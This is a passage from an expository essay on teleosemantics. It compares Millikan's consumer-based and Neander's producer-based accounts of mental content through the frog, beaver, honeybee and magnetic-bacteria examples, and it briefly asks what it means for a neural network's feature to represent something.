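# Producer-based and consumer-based teleosemantics, and their application to machine learning models

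## What a theory of mental content has to explain

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that try to explain what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a frog's visual signal seems to be about something in front of the frog. Teleosemantic theories explain this in terms of functions, in roughly the sense in which a heart has the function of pumping blood, and hold that these functions come from a history of natural selection or learning. Philosophers have worked on the approach since the 1980s. Its two best-known versions differ over which functions matter most. Ruth Millikan's focuses chiefly on the mechanism that uses a mental state, and Karen Neander's on the mechanism that produces it. The dispute now also bears on artificial neural networks, because researchers often report that some internal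 state of a network "represents" a city or a date.

The *content* of a state is what it represents, and this determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of nerve firing. *Misrepresentation* occurs when the vehicle is present but what it represents is not the case.

### The frog

The standard example comes from neurophysiology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while moving objects in front of the eye. They found four main groups of fibres, each responsive to a different pattern in the image. Philosophers mostly care about the group the team called net convexity detectors. These fibres respond when a small dark object moves into their receptive field, and they keep responding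 if it stops there. They do not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object or to a change in the general lighting, and they barely respond to objects lighter than their background.

One demonstration used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's eye view. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved the photograph in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

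The frog's behaviour fits this. Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a frog "will starve to death surrounded by food if it is not moving", yet it will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat.

"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" names each fibre after the quality in the stimulus that excites it most, so it calls some of them "convexity" fibres. But it also mentions a temptation to call these fibres "bug perceivers", a name that instead describes what the fibres are good for.

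(A caution about the evidence: the frogs lay still on a cork platform during the recordings, so the experiment shows what excites the fibres, not that these fibres trigger the snap. Philosophers usually run the two together and speak of one signal, which small dark moving things cause and which sets off the tongue. The simplification does little harm here, because the puzzle arises for any state with those causes and effects.)

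Does the signal mean "food", "fly" or "small dark moving thing"? The choice matters because it settles when the frog is mistaken.

| What sets off the signal | If it means "food" | If it means "fly" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A dark scrap of meat on a thread | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A dark pellet rolling past | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
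| An experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, really do try to catch a hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). The table has no row for a motionless fly because such a fly produces no signal, and without a signal there can be no mistake, whatever the signal means.

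The physiology does not determine which column is correct. Two people can agree about what excites the fibre, what frogs do and what frogs eat, and still disagree about whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

### Being a representation, and having this content

The question about the three columns assumes that the signal represents something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the representational status question, which is what makes a state a representation at all, from the content-determination question, which is what gives a representation one content rather than another. Most of the literature is about content-determination, but a complete theory must answer both questions.

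Many philosophers treat the capacity for misrepresentation as a condition of being a representation. Smoke is a sign of fire, and anyone can learn from it that there is a fire, but smoke without fire is not false, whereas a belief that there is a fire can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same contrast with measles. If Colleen's spots really are measles spots, she must have measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" doesn't guarantee that she does, and it means the same whether she is ill or well. A theory on which no state could ever be mistaken would lose the feature that separates beliefs from smoke.

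### The cat and the fox

The crude causal theory, the simplest naturalistic theory, has this problem. A naturalistic theory explains content without using words such as "means" or "intends", which would assume what it has to explain. The crude causal theory holds that a state R represents that an F is present if and only if every occurrence of R is caused by the presence of an F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version of an argument from Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) in which Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause. When a small fox causes it, we would naturally say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat. But under the theory, a state represents whatever causes every occurrence of it, and the cause is now always "a cat or a small fox", not always a cat. The content of Joan's belief is therefore "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Every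 other apparent error can be redescribed as a true belief in the same way. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the theory gives the content as "cat or fox" when it should be "cat".

*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) had already made the point in a general form. A merely possible situation cannot cause anything, so if S causes R, then S obtains. Suppose that S is the truth condition of R *because* S causes R. Then whenever R has S as its truth condition, S obtains and R is true.

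An obvious repair is to ask for less than "every". Perhaps R represents whatever it correlates with best. This makes things no better. Suppose that cats cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of Joan's state and foxes cause the other five. Then the probability that a cat is present, given the state, is 0.95, while the probability that a cat or a fox is present is 1. In general

P(S or T | R) ≥ P(S | R),

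so a rule that rewards the better correlation will never prefer the narrower content when the wider one covers more of the cases. Nor does it help to say that the fox was a fluke. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, points out that people can be wrong systematically. If someone takes shrews for mice as a matter of course, then shrews cause that person's "mouse" state quite reliably.

Fred Dretske proposed another solution in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a state's content is fixed by correlations during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only cats are around, and that later uses are correct or mistaken by that standard. Fodor doubted that anyone could draw a principled line between learning a symbol and using it after learning, and he noted that the proposal cannot account for errors in innate representations. His main objection was that a fox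 that triggers the state after training would also have triggered it during training if one had been there. The training therefore connected the state with cats or foxes, even if no fox appeared. One can reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner, but then the content depends on the teacher's intentions, and intentions are among the things a naturalistic theory has to explain.

The problem of distal content concerns the links of a single causal chain, whereas the disjunction problem concerns alternative causes present on different occasions. In an example from Ryder (2009), *Problems of representation II*, a car's fuel gauge responds to the petrol in the tank through the current in its lead wire. The frog's signal likewise depends on the fly through reflected light and cells in the retina. A theory has to explain how the signal could have *distal content*, which is content about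 an object in the environment rather than about the light (or, in other systems, the sound or text) through which that object affects the system.

### Functions, and why they leave room for failure

Causal theorists often tried to exclude the foxes by saying that R represents what causes it when conditions are normal. Fodor noticed that this sounds convincing only for things that are *for* something. A thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so it gives a wrong reading when its tube has lost its vacuum. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the owner's body heat, but since the coin isn't for measuring anything, there seems to be no reason to say that it represents the air temperature while body heat merely interferes.

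People's intentions settle what a thermometer is for, so a naturalistic theory needs purposes that nobody intended, and biology appears to supply them. Hearts pump blood and also thump, but only the pumping is their function. In 1973, Larry Wright connected this with the idea that hearts are there in order to pump. Millikan and Neander developed the idea into what philosophers now call a *selected-effects function*, which is the effect of a part that explains why selection favoured or retained parts of its kind. In Neander's 1991 definition, which she framed for physiology, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that raised the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genotype.

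This definition permits malfunction because it bases a part's function on the history of its type, not on what the individual part can do. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin. If Joe's pineal gland is damaged and cannot secrete any, it still has that function because of what ancestral glands did, so it counts as defective and not just different. On an account that defines a part's function as some portion of what the part is actually disposed to do, Joe's gland does not have this function, because it has no disposition to secrete melatonin, and so nothing is wrong with it.

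Some philosophers deny that functions need a history. The main rival account, which goes back to Cummins (1975), identifies a part's function with its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system. Defenders of selected effects object that this does not adequately explain malfunction. Their opponents have replied that biology can do without the notion of malfunction, or that an abnormal part is simply a statistically unusual one. The first reply is awkward for a theory of content, because malfunction was the reason for introducing functions.

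Natural selection over generations is also not the only process on offer. Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske all allow functions that arise in other ways, such as through learning or conditioning, and Justin Garson extends the idea to neural structures that persist while their competitors disappear. (Whether training gives functions to the parts of an artificial network is a separate dispute.)

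If Joan's state has the function of occurring when a cat is present, then the fox has caused a failure of function. This failure doesn't change the history that gave the state its function, so error is possible again. Fodor still saw a problem. If a mechanism's function is to generate R when and only when S obtains, R can be false only when something about the mechanism or its circumstances is abnormal, and it is not obvious that all false beliefs are like that.

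### Producer and consumer

A mechanism with a function can make mistakes, but that does not settle which of the frog's snaps are mistakes. Selection favoured the frog's visual machinery both because it responded to small dark moving things and because those responses got the frog food. One way to make progress is to distinguish two mechanisms in this history that have different jobs.

The *producer* is the mechanism that generates a representation, and the *consumer* is the mechanism that uses it to do its own job. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the prey-catching system, the motor mechanisms that turn the visual system's signal into a flick of the tongue. The consumer's job is to get the frog fed, and it succeeds when there is food where the tongue lands. The producer responds to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Millikan's account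 starts from the consumer, so it gives the signal the content "frog food". Neander's starts from the producer and gives the signal a content close to "small, dark, moving thing". The pellet therefore fools a healthy frog on Millikan's account but not on Neander's.

### Neural networks, briefly

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that computes its output in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of *weights* W, adds an offset b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f, giving h = f(Wx + b). The numbers in h are the layer's *activations*. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while the activations change with every input, so activations are the closest counterpart to the firing of the frog's fibre. Training sets the weights. A program scores the network's output with a single number, the *loss* L, which is higher for worse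 outputs. It then shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers L, to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats the process a very large number of times.

The first and largest stage of training a language model, *pre-training*, consists of *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the same network further to produce outputs that people approve of, that are accurate or that earn some reward. Researchers studying the inside of a trained network look for *features*, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they treat as one unit of meaning. They may train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from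 the activations, or make an *intervention*, changing an activation to see how the output changes.

Researchers who report that a feature represents X are often in much the same position as Lettvin's team. They have a record of which inputs excite the feature most and a rule for turning that record into a name. Suppose that a feature is strongly active on passages about cats and also on a few about foxes. Either the network has mistaken foxes for cats, or the feature represents the category "cat or fox" and has made no mistake. More examples of the same kind will not settle which is true, for the same reason that the crude causal theory failed. They also will not show whether the feature represents cats or only the words people use for cats, since a text-only model receives only text. Intervening on the feature adds evidence about how later layers use the activation, but the researcher still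 has to decide how far a state's content depends on its uses rather than its causes. The claim that a feature represents X implies that it could be wrong about X under some conditions, and specifying those conditions requires a theory of content.

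## Millikan's consumer-based account, 1984 onwards

Ruth Millikan set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and gave a shorter version in "Biosemantics" (1989). Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in the introduction to a volume of essays on her work, report that she originally wanted to explain how sentences have truth conditions, and that the application to simple animals was a by-product. Most discussions of the theory are nevertheless about frogs and bees.

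Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, writes that the theory has to distinguish false representations, such as a false alarm, from things that are not representations at all, such as a puddle. A theory that describes only the relation between a true representation and what it represents cannot account for the difference, because neither the false alarm nor the puddle stands in that relation to any danger. Millikan's solution is to add functions. The mechanism behind the alarm has the function of producing things that stand in that relation, and nothing behind the puddle does.

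### Proper functions

Millikan calls selected-effects functions *proper functions*, and defines them to cover more than biology. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways an item can have one. Roughly, an item has F as a *direct* proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the properties it copied from them, and if it exists because they did F. An item has F as a *derived* proper function if it was made by a device whose own function is to do F by making such items. In her example, the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin has the direct function of matching the skin to the background, which hides the animal from predators. A particular chameleon's pattern has the derived function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has had that pattern before.

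The definition mentions copying but not genes, so it also applies to words. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that speakers keep using a grammatical form because it has the effect they want on hearers often enough, and that hearers keep responding in the usual way because they benefit often enough. The declarative form, as in "it is raining", survives because enough of its uses produce true beliefs. If too many of the sentences people heard were false, nobody could learn the language.

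### The procedure

One can set out Millikan's account of content as a procedure with four steps.

1. Identify the producer and the consumer. Natural selection or learning must have fitted them to cooperate with each other.
2. Find the consumer's function, which is the effect that kept consumers of its kind in existence.
3. Look at the past occasions on which earlier consumers had that effect and so helped to preserve their kind. Ignore the occasions on which they failed, however many there were.
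4. Find the mapping between signals and states of affairs that held on the successful occasions and helps to explain the success. The content of a signal is the state of affairs that this mapping assigns to it.

Millikan calls an explanation of how a type of thing has historically performed its function a *Normal explanation*, and the circumstances it must include *Normal conditions*. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, stresses that the explanation relevant to content is the least detailed one that still explains how the function was performed. For a heart, this explanation includes the supply of oxygen, the closed circuit of vessels and the regular electrical impulses. A more detailed explanation would include where the impulses come from, and a complete one would include the fact that gravity stayed constant. In Artiga's compact version of the theory, R represents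 S if and only if R stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions, and S is the state that the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's success must include.

### The beaver and the bee

A beaver that detects danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers dive for cover. The producer is the mechanism inside the beaver that causes the slap, and the consumers are the response mechanisms of the beavers that hear it. The consumers' function is to get beavers away from danger, because that is what they did when diving helped ancestral beavers to survive. When there was no danger, a dive only wasted energy. An explanation of why diving helped therefore has to mention danger, which is why the splash means that there is danger at that place and time.

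The place and time of the splash are part of the signal. A splash at the north end of a pond at dusk maps onto danger there at dusk, and a splash elsewhere an hour later maps onto danger elsewhere an hour later. This helps show why the splash doesn't mean that there is oxygen, even though a fleeing beaver needs oxygen as well as something to flee from. Ryder and colleagues explain that splashes vary in time and place with danger but not with anything about oxygen, so oxygen has no part in the mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar answer from several interpreters, who count only those conditions that do not Normally hold when the signal is absent. This excludes oxygen, which is present whether or not a beaver slaps its tail.

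The honeybee's waggle dance is a richer case. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, which includes a "waggle run". The direction and length of the run vary from dance to dance, and the watching bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on them. With θ for the angle between the run and the vertical, and w for the length of the run, the mapping is

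A bee dance (θ, w) performed at hive l and time t corresponds to nectar at time t, at angle θ from the direction of the sun and at distance g(w) from l.

A dance at 84 degrees to the vertical therefore maps onto nectar 84 degrees from the direction of the sun. If the bee turns its dance by another 10 degrees, the location that the dance represents turns by 10 degrees too. The function g converts the length of a run into the length of a flight. No one has to look inside the dance to find g, because it depends on how far watching bees flew in response to each length of run on the flights that ended at nectar. If their ancestors had flown twice as far in response to the same dances, and had found nectar there, the same dances would now represent places twice as far away. (The distances in metres in the philosophical papers are for illustration only. Artiga says in a note that his own are not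 accurate.)

A bee dance at exactly 84 degrees would have content even if no bee had ever danced at that angle before. Selection favoured a mechanism that relates dances to directions in general, and each dance derives its function from that mechanism. A new pattern on a chameleon has a function for the same reason.

Some philosophers doubt that bee dances have truth conditions. According to Ryder and colleagues' summary of his essay in the same volume, Michael Rescorla argues that explanations in scientific psychology require truth conditions, but explanations of bee and bacterial behaviour do not. Millikan replies that he never gives a non-circular account of what truth conditions explain in psychology. On her account, they explain how an animal's behaviour comes to fit its surroundings, while allowing that it can fail to fit. It's reasonable of her to ask what more he wants, but a biologist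 could accept every step of the procedure and still decline to call the result a truth condition.

### The frog and distal content

By the same steps, Millikan concludes that the frog's signal has the content "frog food here now", because when the prey-catching system fed ancestral frogs, it did so because there was food where the tongue landed. The theory doesn't assign the content "fly", because the frogs benefited from the thing being food, whether or not it was a fly. Nor does it assign "small dark moving thing", because such things did the frogs no good unless they were food.

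This also gives the signal distal content. Light and retinal images have never nourished frogs, so a theory that bases content on what the consumer needs has a reason to exclude them from the signal's content.

Dretske (1986) gives a well-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align with magnetic north and so direct the bacteria down into sediment that is relatively free of oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can instead lead them up to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation, but Dretske saw that one could equally say that the magnetosomes have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they indicated it correctly. The bacteria detect the sediment only by detecting the field, so selection for indicating one was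 also selection for indicating the other. On Millikan's theory, the magnetosomes represent the direction of low oxygen, because low oxygen kept the bacteria alive, so the bar magnet produces a misrepresentation.

A drawback of this solution is that it lets a state represent something its producer cannot detect. Nothing in the frog's eye responds to nutritional value, for example, and nothing in the bacterium responds to oxygen. Some of the best-known objections to Millikan's theory are based on this.

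### Why successes can be rare

Normal conditions need not be common. As Artiga points out, a sperm can perform its function only if there is an ovum to fertilise, and for nearly all sperm there isn't one. Millikan gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. A mechanism has to succeed only often enough for selection to preserve it, and how often that is depends on how much a success helps the organism and how much a failure harms it.

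Some simple arithmetic makes the point for beavers. Suppose that an unnecessary dive costs a beaver c, that a dive from real danger brings a benefit b, and that a fraction p of splashes coincide with danger. Diving then pays on average if

pb > (1 − p)c, or in other words p > c/(b + c).

If one escape makes up for 99 wasted dives, diving at every splash benefits beavers as long as more than one splash in a hundred is a true alarm. The splash could then be false almost every time and still mean "danger". Under a theory on which signals represent whatever they correlate with best, the splash would instead represent whatever beavers usually slap at, such as floating logs.

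This also weakens Fodor's worry that, on a theory based on functions, falsehood must always involve something abnormal. A false alarm does involve something that isn't Normal in Millikan's sense, since there is no danger. But most alarms can be false even when every beaver is healthy.

### How much work does the mapping do?

Millikan requires representations to belong to a system in which changes to a representation correspond to changes in what it represents. She calls this correspondence an *isomorphism*. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping between two sets that preserves some structure. If I is the mapping from dances to directions, f turns a dance by 10 degrees, and g turns a direction by 10 degrees, then for any dance x

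I(f(x)) = g(I(x)).

Turning the dance and then looking up its content gives the same result as looking up its content and then turning that.

Millikan uses this requirement to explain *productivity*, the capacity of a system to represent things that nobody has represented before. At times she has given the requirement a larger role. In 2004 she called teleosemantics "a theory only of how representations can be false or mistaken" and said that it must rest on a more basic theory of what representing is. She takes the more basic relation to be isomorphism, which she compares to picturing.

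Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that isomorphism cannot bear this weight, because there is far too much of it. Any two sets of the same size have one-to-one mappings between them, and two sets of five already have 120. The demand that the mapping should preserve structure doesn't help unless someone says which structure. Take any mapping I and any operation f on the dances. To define a matching operation on locations, start from a location, go back to its dance, apply f, and go forward again to a location. In symbols,

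g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))).

So a matching g always exists, however odd it may be. Shea illustrates the point with two imaginary codes for bees.

| Waggles in the dance | Distance under code I | Distance under code I* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Code I follows a simple rule, 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, while code I* follows no simple rule. But if watching bees had flown the distances in the right-hand column, and had found nectar there often enough, Millikan's procedure would make I* the correct code. The history of how consumers reacted and when they succeeded determines which code is correct. The isomorphism is therefore a result of the theory of content and does not help explain content.

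Shea means this as a friendly correction, and he keeps a smaller role for mappings that match one natural relation with another. Code I extends to cases outside the table, so a dance of six waggles would represent nectar at 50 metres, whereas Code I* is only a list and assigns no meaning to six waggles. He also thinks that some consumers exploit a structural match. Someone who measures two routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shorter relies on distances on the paper corresponding to distances on the ground. He doubts that bees do anything similar, because the jumbled code would serve them just as well if each dance were equally reliable.

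He also cautions against calling the dance productive in the way that a language is. The angle of a dance represents a direction whatever the length of the run, and the length represents a distance whatever the angle. Each is true or false by itself, whereas the words "is tall" are true or false only with a subject.

In her reply, which Ryder and colleagues summarise, Millikan largely accepts the main criticism. She says that by "isomorphism" she had always meant a correspondence between natural relations. She disagrees on two points. She thinks that even codes like I* are productive in a sense, because their elements can be substituted for one another. She also denies that the bees rely only on correlations between dances and nectar. A dance that is true by accident serves the watching bees as well as one that came about in the proper way, so the match between dance and location must explain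 their success.

Shea seems to be right about the order of explanation. This is only a minor problem for Millikan's theory, though, because the fourth step of the procedure requires the mapping that explains the consumer's past successes, not just any isomorphism.

### Representations that face both ways

This report has so far treated signals only as descriptions, but a beaver's splash also gets other beavers to dive. Millikan begins with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the contents of the bag are wrong if it is a shopping list, and the list is wrong if it is an inventory. A shopping list is a *directive* representation, and an inventory is a *descriptive* one.

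Millikan distinguishes directive from descriptive representations. A representation is directive if its function is to guide its consumer to bring about the condition it represents. Desires are directive, even though most of them may never be fulfilled. A descriptive representation gets its content from the conditions under which its consumer succeeds. My belief that there's an umbrella in the hall closet can help me stay dry only if there is one there.

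*Pushmi-pullyu representations*, which Millikan named after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, are descriptive and directive at once. When a hen finds food, she calls to her chicks. The call's function is to bring them over to eat, so it has the directive content "come here and eat". It succeeds only if there is food, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". The call leads straight to action. The chicks presumably don't work out what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Bee dances are similar, with the contents "nectar at such a place" and "go there".

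According to Millikan, pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. Pure descriptions and pure goals are useful to an animal only when combined with each other, so an animal with either needs at least a simple capacity for practical inference, which an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations does not need. The bees in her example may have a little of this capacity, since she mentions in a note evidence that a bee will ignore a dance for nectar at a spot where, in its experience, there is a large body of water. She thinks that people have pushmi-pullyu representations too. An intention to go out tonight directs my behaviour and also describes a future that I can plan around. By declaring a meeting adjourned, the chair both tells people what is happening and gets them to leave.

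Artiga objects that if one adds this idea to the core of Millikan's theory, *every* representation becomes a pushmi-pullyu representation, and the main reason for introducing the idea disappears. In the core theory, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect in response. According to the pushmi-pullyu principle as Artiga states it, a representation directs whatever effect it has the function of making its consumer produce. Together, these claims make it hard to find a representation that directs nothing. Yet Millikan needs purely descriptive beliefs to contrast with the hen's call.

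Millikan's best reply may be that a belief doesn't have the job of producing any particular effect. The belief about the umbrella can lead me to fetch it, to lend it to a neighbour or to conclude that Susan has returned it, depending on what else I want and believe. This reply works only if helping to satisfy whatever desires there are doesn't count as a particular effect, and Millikan would have to say why it doesn't. Artiga leaves open whether teleosemanticists should give up the pushmi-pullyu idea or revise the core theory.

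### Papineau's version

David Papineau developed a related theory at about the same time, but he starts from desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a desire for food and a belief together send me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed. One objection is that a desire for food leads to eating, to the uptake of nutrients and eventually to more offspring, and it is not obvious which of these the desire is for. Papineau answers that it is for the most immediate effect that is specific to the desire, though critics doubt that this settles every case. Another objection is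 that beliefs never act alone. My trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is, so Papineau isolates what a belief contributes by comparing different sets of beliefs that include it. Even if all of them are true, the trip can fail for reasons about which I have no beliefs. Papineau used to doubt that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with determinate contents. His *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a more general account in terms of producers and consumers, on which the behaviour of the vervet monkeys that hear an alarm call determines the call's truth condition, and his theory of beliefs and desires becomes a special case of this account.

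### The label "consumer theory"

Many philosophers call Millikan's account a consumer theory, usually meaning that the producer makes no difference to *what* a representation represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan rejects this reading, but that many passages in her earlier work suggest it, especially in "Biosemantics". On her account, the consumer's needs fix the mapping, but the producer has the function of making signals that fit it, and without such a producer there would be no representation.

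Millikan writes that, when all goes well, the producing mechanisms respond to the organism's situation by making representations appropriate to it. Her more recent work, up to 2017 and beyond, puts more emphasis on producers. She has also appealed to producers to answer the complaint that her theory yields absurdly specific contents, such as "food with no infection and no crow nearby". She replies that the frog's signal could mean that only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that mapped onto that condition, which would require sensitivity to signs of infections and crows.

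Millikan does not accept that producers have the function of carrying information, which is Neander's view of the senses. Ryder and colleagues present Millikan's counterexample, in which someone concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief carries no information about where Dennett is, since it would have arisen even if he had been elsewhere. But it is true, and anyone who acts on it by going next door to talk to him will succeed. Millikan concludes that selection favours producers for making true representations, however they manage it. Her critics can reply that a visual system can make true representations only by responding to what it can detect, so selection for truth was also selection for particular responses.

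Millikan also says that producers and consumers can share components, and that a single mechanism can do both jobs at once. In another of the essays that Ryder and colleagues introduce, Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses research on rats' internal maps and suggests that nothing in the rat's brain reads the map as a distinct step, and Millikan agrees that there may be no reader.

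## Objections to fixing content by use, 1986 to 2001

Fred Dretske's 1986 teleosemantic theory starts with what a signal reveals about its causes, whereas Millikan's starts with what the signal's consumer needs. Dretske called the relation between a signal and what it reveals *indication*, and proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

Indication is a strict relation. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, R indicates C if and only if C obtains and

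P(C | R) = 1,

provided that certain background conditions hold, which Dretske called *channel conditions*. A fuel gauge at "full" indicates a full tank as long as the wiring is sound. Nothing can indicate what is not so, and Dretske therefore needed functions to make room for misrepresentation.

The strictness causes trouble because it seems that one must already know what a state represents before one can list its channel conditions. Ryder points out that recognising a tuba may take good light, while recognising a star takes darkness. Millikan's theory needs no such list, because a beaver's splash only has to have coincided with danger often enough for diving to be useful. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks that parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

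### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske noticed a different difficulty, in ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The lines of the earth's magnetic field are inclined, so bacteria that swim along them head down towards oxygen-free sediment, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains. When an experimenter diverts the bacteria with a bar magnet, their own magnets misrepresent only if they have the function of indicating that sediment. Dretske concluded that his theory, as it stood, did not settle whether they have that function or the function of indicating local magnetic north.

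Giving the bacteria a second sense organ would not solve the problem. Suppose they could also find the sediment by sensing that the light was getting dimmer. Selection for indicating oxygen-free water would then also have been selection for indicating "magnetic north or dim light". This content is clumsier than "magnetic north", but it still makes bacteria diverted by a bar magnet correct.

Dretske's solution was to say that a creature has states with determinate content only if it can learn any number of new cues for the same distal feature. Suppose a dog learns to expect dinner from the rattle of a tin, then from a bell, then from the sight of its owner's apron. Its state can't have the function of indicating "rattle or bell or apron", because the dog may later learn more cues, while dinner stays the same throughout.

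A sceptic can answer that on any given day the dog has learned a limited number of cues, so there is always a list of them. Dretske has to reply that a function which persists while the list changes cannot be the function of indicating what is on the list, and philosophers still disagree about whether this works. The learning requirement also creates a problem for perception, because much of an animal's sensory equipment is innate, and an innate state with a fixed set of triggers would have no determinate content and so could not misrepresent anything. In 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement except for the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left him without an account of how innate perceptual states come to represent objects rather than the light those objects reflect.

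### Properties that occur together and properties that act together

The bacteria raise a problem about the links in a causal chain, and in 1990 Jerry Fodor raised another about several properties of the same object. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's environment every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Then a frog that snaps at flies makes the same snaps and gets the same meals as a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. A biologist can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. But if the content of the signal depends on the biologist's choice of words, the theory hasn't explained content in naturalistic terms.

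(Fodor sometimes made the point with odder properties, such as being a fly or a pellet. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies that if there were no pellets around when frogs evolved, he could as well have used "fly or flying pig". Every theory that mentions properties has to set such inventions aside, so it is unfair to hold them against teleosemantics in particular.)

Many teleosemanticists answered Fodor with a distinction from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. In Sober's illustration, a child shakes a toy in which balls fall through layers of holes that get smaller further down. The small balls, which all happen to be red, end up at the bottom. The toy selects *for* small balls, because size determines which balls get through, but this is also selection *of* red ones. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*,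 describes how philosophers applied this to frogs. If dark specks had come with pellets instead of flies, the detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. They concluded that selection was for detecting flies, and that responding to darkness was only a means of doing so.

Goode and Griffiths (1995) showed that this argument is hard to limit. If flies had not improved the frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By the same reasoning, selection was for detecting fitness-enhancing things, so the frog's signal, like every other representation that natural selection has produced, means "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga thinks that both sides misapply Sober's distinction, but the absurd result is a good reason to be cautious about using such counterfactuals to decide what a signal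 means.

Neander (1995) described a form of indeterminacy that does not depend on properties always occurring together. In her example, selection in a population of antelopes favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered form increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. As a result, they are better fed, more resistant to disease, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates. To find the function of the new haemoglobin, one asks what it did that caused selection to favour it, but it did all of these things, and each contributed.

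The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and this fed the frog and so helped it survive and reproduce. This is true even if many small dark moving things are inedible and much of the available food is pale and still. Fodor's unrealistic assumption makes the problem easier to see, but Neander's version of the problem doesn't depend on it.

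Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013), uses probability theory to show why selection history alone can't determine content. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a detector that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and makes him grab and eat it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him. For illustration, suppose he meets 100 of them, of which 80 are peaches that each add 10 units to his fitness and the other 20 each subtract 2.

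| What the detector is for | Correct signals | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | 80, worth 10 each | 20, costing 2 each | 760 |
| Orange round things | 100, worth 7.6 on average | none | 760 |

The totals match because both rows describe the same 100 meals. Natural selection was sensitive to the total, which doesn't determine how to divide the meals into successes and mistakes. A true signal is worth more if the signal means "peach", but more of the signals are true if it means "orange round thing". A theory of content needs some further principle to choose between the two meanings, and Millikan's is that the needs of the consumer take priority.

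### Infected flies and doomed hoverflies

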